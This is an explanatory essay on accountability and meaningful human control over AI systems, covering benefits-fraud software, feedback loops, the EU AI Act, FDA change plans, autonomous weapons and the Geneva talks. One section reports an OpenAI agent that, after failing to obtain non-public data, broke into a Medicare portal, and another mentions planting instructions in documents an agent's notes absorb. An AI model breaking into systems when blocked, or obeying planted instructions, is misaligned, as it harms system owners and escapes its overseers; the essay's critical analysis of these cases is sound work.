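Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The total number of examinations, including those with the AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than before the AI was introduced. Either their skill fell by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. A better test would also follow similar centres without AI over the same months, and would run longer to find out whether the skill comes back with practice.

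People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students learning mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss. Because the experiment was randomised, it is stronger evidence than the Polish study, though it tested teenagers learning mathematics and not staff learning a job.

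The benefits agency could face both problems, and might not notice until a claimant appealed and nobody could judge whether the software was right. It could have each officer fully investigate two claims a day without seeing the software's verdict. At 15 minutes each, the two would take half an hour of the officer's six hours of daily reviewing. Nobody has tested whether two a day would be enough.

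### When the software chooses the steps

Robodebt's designers fixed every step in advance, so a lawyer could read the rule and see what was wrong with it. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a harmful step may be one that nobody approved or even imagined.

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without some of the usual safeguards of its public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence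 that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details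 until 22 September.

The prime minister's office found out 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover and record it and another 29 to report it, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

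OpenAI has answered for the delay, but it is harder to say who decided on the break-in. Whoever set the task presumably wanted figures on medical spending and expected the agent to find them lawfully. A human researcher whom the institute had turned down would have had to ask a supervisor for help, give up, or knowingly decide to break in. When the agent's attempt failed, it simply tried somewhere else. A person clearly did decide to run it without the usual safeguards and with access to other people's systems. An inquiry could reasonably ask who made that decision, and what they knew about how such agents behave when they cannot get the data they need.

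An agent's logs can be more complete than any caseworker's notes, and OpenAI could still work out in August what had happened in June. However, the caseworker could not stop a payment until her supervisor had read her reasons, while the agent could go on without anyone at OpenAI reading its log. The agent entered the portal late on a Thursday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so people should have been at work there whom the agent could have been required to ask.

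## Who answers when a system changes after approval

The person who let OpenAI's agent run without its usual safeguards decided before the agent had done anything, as most people who approve systems do. An agency might test its software in January, have a manager approve it, and use it for years while the software or the conditions it is used in change. If the software wrongly stops a payment in June, it may no longer be the system the manager approved. Whether she should still answer for the mistake depends on what changed, who could have noticed the change and who could have prevented the mistake.

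### Five ways to change

Some systems keep learning while in use. Suppose the benefits software adjusts its scores after every verdict an officer enters. The officers then change the software without intending to, and each sees only a fraction of the verdicts. Developers will notice a change only if they regularly rerun the software on the same set of past claims and compare the scores. The January approval describes the software's starting state and how it learns, but not what it has learned since.

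Periodic retraining is easier to control because developers choose the data and when to retrain. They can test the new version against the old one, and if someone with authority accepts the result, the agency has a new approval. If they skip the test, the agency has approval only for a version it no longer uses.

A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can replace it overnight without the agency choosing the change or knowing about it. Officers may notice only that the flags look different. The supplier knows what it changed but not how the change affects the agency's claimants. A contract can require notice of changes and a trial period. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends that contracts for AI consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life.

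An AI agent's behavior can change while its model stays the same, if it saves notes from one task and reads them before the next. Say an agent that prepares files for the officers finds one forged payslip from a local bakery and notes that the bakery's payslips are unreliable. The agent then treats everyone who has worked there with suspicion. The version number is the same as in January, so someone would have to read the notes to find the problem. An outsider could also plant a note by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

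Finally, a system's surroundings may change while the system stays the same. If local employers switch from monthly to weekly pay, software that learned from monthly payslips may start flagging honest people. The January test results may no longer apply, because they came from the people claiming at that time. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires staff to monitor both a system's performance and the conditions in which it operates.

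Matthias's argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do applies most directly to continuous learning. Even then, somebody decided to let the system learn without checks. The other cases usually raise a more specific question, such as why the agency accepted updates without notice or never read the agent's notes.

### A perfect score

Retraining can also hide a system's mistakes from the people responsible for it. Suppose the agency retrains its software on its own records, which list every unflagged claim as honest. On a typical day the officers confirm 80 frauds. The other 9,920 claims are recorded as honest, including 20 fraudulent ones that nobody opened. When developers check how many of the recorded frauds the software caught, they find 80 out of 80, although it actually caught 80 out of 100.

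This measure can never get worse, because the records include only the frauds the software caught. If fraudsters find a way round the software and 60 of the day's 100 frauds escape, the recorded detection rate will be 40 out of 40. The manager would see perfect detection and half as many frauds as before, and might conclude that the software was deterring fraud.

The new version's training data also counts the 20 missed frauds as honest claims. If many of them involve an invented landlord, the retrained software rates such claims as less likely to be fraudulent than before.

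Everyone involved could have done their job correctly. The officers' verdicts and the developers' arithmetic were right. The mistake was to record "not checked" as "honest", which a programmer may have done just to fill an empty field. An inquiry should establish who chose that label and who accepted a perfect score without asking where it came from.

### Looking where the data came from

More data will not necessarily correct such a mistake. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to show why. In the model, a police force has one officer for two districts. An urn contains red balls for the first district and black balls for the second, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime, the force adds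 another ball of the same colour. It adds no ball for the other district, because the officer is not there to see any crimes.

Even if crime is equally common in both districts, the urn can settle at almost any mixture of red and black, not necessarily half and half, depending on the balls it started with and the luck of the early draws. The force may never learn that crime is equally common in both, however long it collects data.

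Small differences in crime between the districts have a larger effect. Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a crime on a visit to the first district and an 11 per cent chance in the second. Ensign and colleagues assume that police visits should be proportional to crime, so the second district should get 11 visits in every 21, or 52.4 per cent. But even if the urn reaches that mixture, the officer will visit the second district more often and be more likely to see crime on each visit there. About 54.8 per cent of the new balls will therefore be black, which pushes the mixture away from the right one. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the force will send the officer almost exclusively to the second district.

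They found the same pattern in a simulation based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When they compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the top district should have received 56.7 per cent of the policing, but the model eventually sent all of it there.

Crime reports from residents reduce the error, because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. If the force gives these reports and the officer's own observations equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second district a share of 53.6 per cent, close to the correct 52.4. This assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven, and say their solutions might fail if it is.

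Their main solution is to discard some of what the police find in the places they visit most. If an officer spends nine days in ten in one district, the force keeps only one in ten of the crimes found there, and nine in ten of those found in the other district. They tried this in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, by changing only its input data. Its predictions then fluctuated around the right ratio.

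The benefits agency cannot copy this method directly, because it never opens unflagged claims and so has no findings from them to adjust. It first needs the random sample of 100 unflagged claims a day. The officer reads one in 95 unflagged claims, so counting each fraud in the sample as 95 will give roughly the true detection rate of 80 per cent.

Real police forces use more information than a count of past crimes, and benefits software scores individual claims instead of sending someone to a district. But both can wrongly treat a district or claim as problem-free because nobody has checked it.

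### When a change needs a new approval

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn once it is in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A small unplanned change may therefore require a new assessment even when a large planned one does not.

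The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement clearly covers software that adjusts itself after every verdict. It may not cover software that developers retrain by hand once a month, although the same bad records could bias both.

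According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. If an agency retrains a supplier's model in a way the supplier never planned, the agency may have to carry out the new assessment. This is fair if the agency understood what it was taking on, but a supplier might also plan for very few changes so that its customers become responsible for the rest.

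None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the agency's, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, Leaseurope reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements.

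Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Public authorities' systems must eventually comply regardless. But a private employer could install applicant-ranking software in 2027 and avoid the rules by leaving its design alone, even if a better version existed.

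The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, a manufacturer includes a plan in its application for the device. The plan describes each change, the tests a new version must undergo, the results it must achieve, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again.

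A company whose software finds tumours on scans could, for instance, plan to retrain it for new makes of scanner, but couldn't use the plan to start selling it for a different purpose. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. It will also consider changes that the software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. If a retrained version falls short of its pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new authorisation. The 2025 version of the guidance still requires a new submission when a change falls outside the plan, according to Ballard Spahr (2025).

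The American system makes it fairly clear that the FDA should answer for accepting the plan and the manufacturer for following it. But the FDA doesn't review each new version before release, so a weak test in the plan could let through one bad version after another.

### Paying for what a product becomes

A claimant or patient also needs to know who pays when a changed system causes harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones, according to The Art of Service's *EU Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853)*. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* adds that software counts as a product and that failing to provide updates can make it defective.

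A court must also consider a product's ability to learn when it decides whether the product is defective. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that the manufacturer's liability no longer ends when the product reaches the user. As long as the manufacturer can supply updates, it still has control and can be liable for defects that appear later. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Even if unpredictability excuses the manufacturer from blame, as Matthias argued, the manufacturer may now have to pay compensation.

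The directive would still do little for the claimant with the unpaid rent. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a late payment on its own. If the stress made the claimant ill, a court might award compensation for the illness. The claim would be against the software's manufacturer, which might have had no influence over how many payments the agency paused.

### Weapons that change after review

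The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The treaty does not mention software updates, but the International Committee of the Red Cross advised in 2006 that states should also review weapons they have modified.

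It can be hard to tell which updates change a weapon in a way that matters. Suppose lawyers approve a drone that mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a missile launcher. The enemy starts hiding its launchers under tarpaulins, and engineers retrain the drone to recognise them. It now finds more launchers, but it also mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher, because many lorries have tarpaulins too. The drone and its warhead look the same as before, but the drone makes this mistake ten times as often as the version the lawyers approved.

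Staff would probably catch this change if they followed British rules. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose abilities when it learns new ones. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also calls for new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

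An updated system may need a new legal review as well as a new test. If engineers find that the drone now makes ten times as many mistakes, somebody still has to ask a lawyer whether its use would be lawful. JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start of a project and "at any relevant stages", so the project team has to recognise when an update calls for more advice. Even then, if a review takes three weeks and engineers release an update every week, troops will be using a system three versions newer than the one the lawyers reviewed.

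### Freezing the system

An army or agency could avoid this problem by forbidding changes until someone has approved them. The January tests would then still apply to the model in June. But freezing an agent would also mean deleting its notes after every task, so it would have to work out the same things each time.

Freezing a system doesn't stop its surroundings from changing, and often makes it less suited to them. Suppose fraudsters gradually learn what the benefits software looks for, and each month it misses five more of each day's 100 frauds. If it caught 80 a day in January, it would catch 20 a day a year later. The manager would still have a valid test report for that model, but she could hardly use it to defend keeping the software.

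Freezing a system also leaves open any security holes that people discover. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that withholds an update that would close one may be liable for the damage. An agency could sensibly exempt security fixes from a freeze if the repaired version gives the same scores as the old one on a large set of past claims, though this test would not rule out every difference.

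Freezing a system is most attractive when mistakes are serious and the surroundings change slowly. An army could keep the drone's approved version in service while lawyers examined the new one. The approved version would find fewer launchers in the meantime, and those it missed might kill people. A commander can weigh that risk knowingly, but not the new version's error rate, which nobody has measured.

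### Approving a range of change

Alternatively, the manager could approve limits within which the system may change. She could allow monthly retraining as long as each new version caught at least 75 per cent of frauds, flagged no more than 500 claims a day and did not wrongly pause more claims from any one neighbourhood. If a version failed, the agency would keep the old one. The manager could then fairly answer for any version within the limits, because she chose those limits, and the developers could answer for the tests.

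The limits should be set against the originally approved version. If each new version may be one percentage point worse than the last, twelve updates in a year can lower detection from 80 to 68 per cent without a failed test. The FDA has a similar safeguard for when a company brings a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its own device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new submission.

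The main problem is that the agency would replace each version long before it could measure how well that version worked. Its random sample would contain only four or five missed frauds a month. If detection fell from 80 to 75 per cent, the expected monthly number would rise from about 4.4 to 5.5, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance.

The agency could retrain once a year instead of once a month, or pay for a much larger sample. A cheaper method is to keep a set of sampled claims whose true answers it knows and test each new version on them before release. Developers must not train on these claims, and the FDA likewise wants test data to be independent of training data. By the second year the set may contain none of the newest kinds of fraud, so the agency would have to keep adding claims to it.

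Limits also catch only the changes that somebody thought to measure. A test that compared neighbourhoods would miss that the agent was treating former workers at one bakery as a fraud risk. For the benefits agency, allowing the system to change within limits still seems better than freezing it, because fraud changes quickly and the agency can undo most mistakes if it finds them soon enough. The case for allowing changes is much weaker for a weapon, which may kill someone before anyone discovers that a limit was wrong.

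### What the records can prove

Suppose an honest claimant's payment stops in June, and the agency has recorded that version 6 of the software gave the claim a fraud score of 91. If the agency has also kept the older versions and the claim exactly as the software received it, developers can run the claim through them. If version 1 gives it 40 and version 5 gives it 42, the latest retraining almost certainly caused the pause.

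This would identify the change but not show that anyone was careless in approving it. To establish that, an inquiry would need the test results the manager saw, the limits she was applying and the time she signed. If a log showed that she opened a 60-page report for only 30 seconds, that would be hard to defend, even though the log can't show what she understood.

Some systems need more detailed records. If software learns continuously, the agency has to save copies often enough to recover the version that scored the claim. If the agency uses an AI agent, it has to keep the notes that the agent read. Even then, a second run may turn out differently because many models choose their words partly at random. If a supplier has deleted the old model, the agency may be unable to repeat the decision.

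The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will require organisations using these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. If a claimant takes a year to find a lawyer, the logs may already have been deleted. The new Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to keep better records, since it includes duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect in some circumstances, as Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes.

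Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, can quickly stop further harm, but it does not undo earlier harm such as unpaid rent. The fault may also return at the next retraining, because the faulty version's wrong labels stay in the agency's records unless someone removes them. Similarly, restoring an agent's old model would leave its note about the bakery in place.

A rehearsed rollback is also good evidence of who had control. If staff restored version 5 in ten minutes during a drill, the manager can't later claim she had no way to stop version 6. If she learns of the fault on Monday and waits until Thursday to act, the people whose payments stopped in those three days can fairly ask her to explain the delay.

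## What a meaningful statement of human control must contain

If the agency had written down in January who could restore an earlier version and how quickly, the manager could explain her three-day delay more easily and the claimants could better judge her explanation. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for this kind of account, but its 2022 policy mostly doesn't specify what the account should contain. Research on meaningful human control can help specify this, and much of it now treats control as belonging to the whole system of people, software and institutions. On this view, the officer who lifts a pause has some control over the payment, and so do the manager who sets the number of flags, the developers who test each version and the tribunal that can order the agency to pay.

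This lets the agency make up for weak control in one place with stronger control in another. But it also makes it easy to claim that control exists without saying where, which is the main reason to write down where it is exercised.

### From the fire button to the whole system

Article 36, which popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. A briefing paper it published that November set three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information, including the reasons for suggesting a particular target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

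Heather Roff and Richard Moyes expanded this list in a 2016 paper for Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a person who can intervene in time, and accountability to a definite standard. They said control should also cover design and testing before an attack and inquiries after it.

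According to Abbink and colleagues, many governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. It let them keep some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats no longer had to agree on what "autonomy" meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the phrase "meaningful human control" into a philosophical theory. They adapted an account of free will in which people control their actions if they would respond to good reasons to act differently. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

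Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The agency's reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant is not entitled to it. If the software flags people who have recently moved, because many fraudsters in its training data had, it will also flag an honest claimant who moved to look after her father. Developers can test for this fault by changing one fact at a time. Proof that the claimant is entitled to the money should remove the flag, and a new address alone should not create one. Uber's software failed to track in Tempe because it could not respond to the fact that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road.

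Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The agency's developer might know the model thoroughly but think its effects on claimants are someone else's responsibility, while the manager knows she will have to answer for those effects but has only read the supplier's brochure. Tracing would then fail even though the agency could name both people.

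The theory explains how a captain can control a ship's defences without approving each shot, and how an officer who approves every pause may control very little. But it is harder to say whose reasons the system should track when the manager wants to save money and the claimant wants to pay the rent. A system could also respond to all the right reasons for years without being under human control, because control requires that someone be able to change or stop the system if it no longer responds to those reasons.

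### Four properties to design for

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the theory usable by engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2023), which proposes four properties.

People should explicitly define the situations in which the system may operate using moral as well as technical limits. For example, the agency could forbid its software to flag people who cannot answer the telephone, such as someone in intensive care, even if the software can assess their claims perfectly well.

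People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If only a quarter of claims with a fraud score of 90 are fraudulent, an officer who reads that score as a 90 per cent chance of fraud misunderstands it.

A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This requirement resembles the British duty-holder rule, but when the risk is high and control is weak, an organisation could satisfy it by holding nobody very responsible. Under the British rule, the duty holder should not accept such a system at all. A statement of control therefore needs both the requirement and the rule.

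The last property is an explicit link between what the software does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. If the agency records which version scored a claim and who accepted that version, it has half of this link. The person who accepted it must also have known that she was morally responsible for what it does.

### Control over advice

Most of this work began with weapons that choose their own targets. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision-support systems. They begin with three roles that people should play in the use of force. As a fail-safe, a person catches the system's mistakes before they do harm. As an "accountability attractor", a person can fairly answer for the result. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure that a human, not a machine, makes the decision to kill.

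Better software might make the fail-safe less necessary, but however accurate it became, it could not take over the third role, because the point of that role is that a person decides. People who care only about results will see no value in that role. Their disagreement with Amoroso and colleagues is partly moral, so accuracy tests will not settle it.

A decision-support system always leaves the final decision to a person, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that this person is a real fail-safe only if they have the time and information to disagree. They propose that people must be able to check the software's facts, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter its information and advice. At Minab, a reviewer would have needed to be able to find out whether the building still belonged to the base, ask whether it was worth hitting,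 consider who was likely to be inside, and take it off the list.

They suggest three ways to meet this standard. Designers should fit the system to the limits of human attention, commanders should divide responsibilities clearly from design to use, and armed forces should train users to be sceptical of the system as well as familiar with its controls. They think training in scepticism matters partly because marketing has given people exaggerated ideas of what AI can do. The experiment with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training alone will not be enough.

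### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

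Article 14 is among the duties the EU has postponed, so it will not apply to the agency's software until December 2027. Even then, it will not specify how many minutes an officer needs per case. A supplier can build a good override button but has no control over how many officers the agency employs.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. It stresses that operators must be able to override the system without fearing consequences from their employer. The EDPS adds that organisations must allow enough time for the judgement involved. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

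One of its examples shows that an official power to override software can have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The statement "advisers can change the category" would have described the software correctly but left out these obstacles.

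The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals worked with AI recommendations. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. This is a good reason for a statement of human control to specify what reviewers should achieve. If the agency praises officers for the number of frauds they find, it should not expect them to protect honest claimants.

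### Nine things to write down

These requirements and the failures in earlier cases suggest that a statement of human control should contain nine items. It should identify the decision it covers, because stopping a payment and refusing a claim are different decisions with different people in charge. It should specify who controls the decision, what those people see, how long they have, and what they can change or stop, and it should include the limits of their control. Because approval goes out of date, it should also specify which changes to the system are allowed and what would trigger a review. Finally, because accountability requires a forum, it should specify who answers to whom and with what possible consequences.

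In a truthful statement about the agency's present system, the manager would have to write that software stops 500 payments a day without anyone's approval, and that 420 of them belong to honest people. The manager would also have to write that an officer later spends 3.6 minutes on each file, although a proper check takes 15, and sees only what the software has put in it. A manager who signed this could hardly add that the officers have adequate control.

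Suppose she changes the system so that payments continue until an officer has decided to stop them. Her five officers can make 120 proper checks a day. She uses 110 for the software's flags and ten for claims chosen at random, without telling the officers which are which. The agency could then write:

1. The decision. This statement covers stopping a benefit payment on suspicion of fraud. A separate statement covers refusing a claim.
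2. Who controls it. The software proposes up to 110 claims a day. One of five officers decides whether to stop each payment. We judge officers on whether their decisions are right and not on how many payments they stop. The manager sets the number of proposals and officers.
3. What they see. Officers read the claimant's documents in full, search the other department's records and telephone the claimant. They write down a provisional view before they see the software's score.
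4. How long they have. A check takes about 15 minutes, and each officer makes 24 a day. If no officer reaches a claim, we pay it.
5. What they can change or stop. Officers can reject any proposal without a supervisor's permission. Any officer can halt the software, and payments then continue. The manager can restore the previous version in ten minutes and rehearses this twice a year.
6. The limits. No officer reads the other 9,880 claims, which probably include about 82 of the day's 100 frauds. Officers often cannot find out why the software chose a claim.
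7. Permitted changes. The supplier may retrain the software once a year. The manager accepts a new version only if it does at least as well as the original on claims whose true answers we know. The supplier may make security repairs at other times if the scores stay the same.
8. Triggers for review. The manager halts the software if the tribunal overturns more than five decisions in a month, if officers miss more than one in five planted mistakes, or if the average check falls below ten minutes.
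9. Who answers to whom. The officer explains a stopped payment to the claimant the same day, and a different officer hears any appeal by the end of the next working day. The tribunal can order us to pay and to compensate the claimant. The manager answers to the head of the agency and to a parliamentary committee for staffing, the number of proposals and the versions she accepts. The head of the agency can withdraw her authority to use the software.

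Under these rules, a claimant whose payment stops on Monday has a hearing by Tuesday evening and can still pay the rent on Wednesday. The thresholds in item 8 are a first guess, and the agency would have to revise them once it knew how often its officers were wrong.

### Redesign or refusal

The time limit was the reason for most of this redesign, because the manager could not honestly promise 15-minute checks of 500 flags. With 110 proposals a day, the software leads officers to about 18 frauds instead of 80. In return, about 92 honest people a day receive a telephone call, whereas 420 used to lose their money and then wait for an officer.

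To check all 500 flags on the same terms, the agency would need 23 officers. The additional 18 would find about 62 more frauds a day, or roughly 3.5 each, assuming they recognise every fraud they check. If each fraud costs the agency £200, each additional officer would save about £700 a day, which is probably far more than the officer costs. The old arrangement looked cheap largely because honest claimants bore the cost of having too few officers.

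Some systems will fail however the organisation words the statement. Suppose an army wants to send an autonomous weapon into a town to search for enemy fighters, and the commander loses contact with it after launch. Nobody can see what it detects, question its targets in time or call it back. If nobody has tested it in a similar town, its error rate is unknown, so the commander cannot even state the limits. The army could instead restrict the weapon to attacking tanks on an empty road for ten minutes. If the mission has to take place in the town, the commander should refuse to use the weapon.

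A captain could complete the same nine items for a ship's missile defences, listing the settings chosen in advance instead of an approval for each shot. The statement requires someone to have enough control, at some stage, over the harm the system might do, even if no person approves every action.

If the officers still cannot recognise the software's mistakes under the new rules, they have what Bainbridge called an impossible task. The agency would then have to protect claimants in another way, perhaps by continuing every payment until a tribunal had heard the case, or stop using the software for this decision.

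### Is the phrase too vague?

Governments found the phrase "meaningful human control" easy to accept partly because it left so much open. An agency that promised nothing more specific would commit itself to very little. According to Abbink and colleagues, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research suggested in 2014 that meaningful human control was an approach to the problem but not necessarily a solution.

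The nine items are much easier to check. An auditor can find out whether officers really get 15 minutes and whether the manager has rehearsed restoring an old version. The items do not define how much control is enough, but courts have long applied the equally open phrase "reasonable care" and made it more definite case by case. A tribunal could do the same with "meaningful control" if it knew what the officers saw and how long they had.

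A more serious worry is that organisations will use the phrase to justify whatever they already do. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine air defence systems, which armed forces have been automating for decades. They argue that operators often have little real say in particular attacks, and that by treating this as acceptable, governments have quietly lowered the standard of appropriate control. An agency could similarly describe its 3.6-minute reviews in nine items and call them meaningful.

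The statement can resist this only if its standards come from outside current practice. The 15-minute figure was based on what a proper check involves, and the officers had far less time than that. The EDPS also treats oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions, so a trial with planted mistakes could prove the agency wrong. A parliamentary committee might still accept a bad statement, but its members could not later claim they had not been told how little the officers controlled.

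In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof objects instead that the debate focuses on the person who fires the weapon and overlooks the control that armed forces already exercise through planning. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target, and relies on other people to have identified it, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen the weapon. The pilot seems to have little control when considered alone, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody controlled the strike.

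Ekelhof is right, and her argument supports treating control as a property of the whole system. The statement for an air strike should therefore name the planners and specify what they checked. But a mistake in planning can also reach everyone who relies on it, as the outdated record of the school in Minab did. AI now helps to propose targets and match them to weapons, so an army cannot assume that people still control the planning stage, and it needs a statement of human control for that stage too.

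Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the chair of the Geneva talks asked at a consultation whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects a target. They can, provided that what the planners knew is still true when the weapon fires, which is another reason to limit the age of target data.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report containing elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a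 human being operating the system".

The experts also argued over the wording on control. Human Rights Watch (2026) supported draft measures that would let only a person change a system's targets and mission parameters, and would let people deactivate it. It wanted the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control", but the experts changed the wording to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Shortly before the experts adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

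The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft but wanted stricter limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon reaches it. The experts had removed the restriction on objects from an earlier draft.

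At the treaty's review conference on 21 November, governments agreed that the experts should spend 2027 and 2028 working out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They chose the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Governments put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia thought existing law sufficient. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed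 to negotiate binding rules at once.

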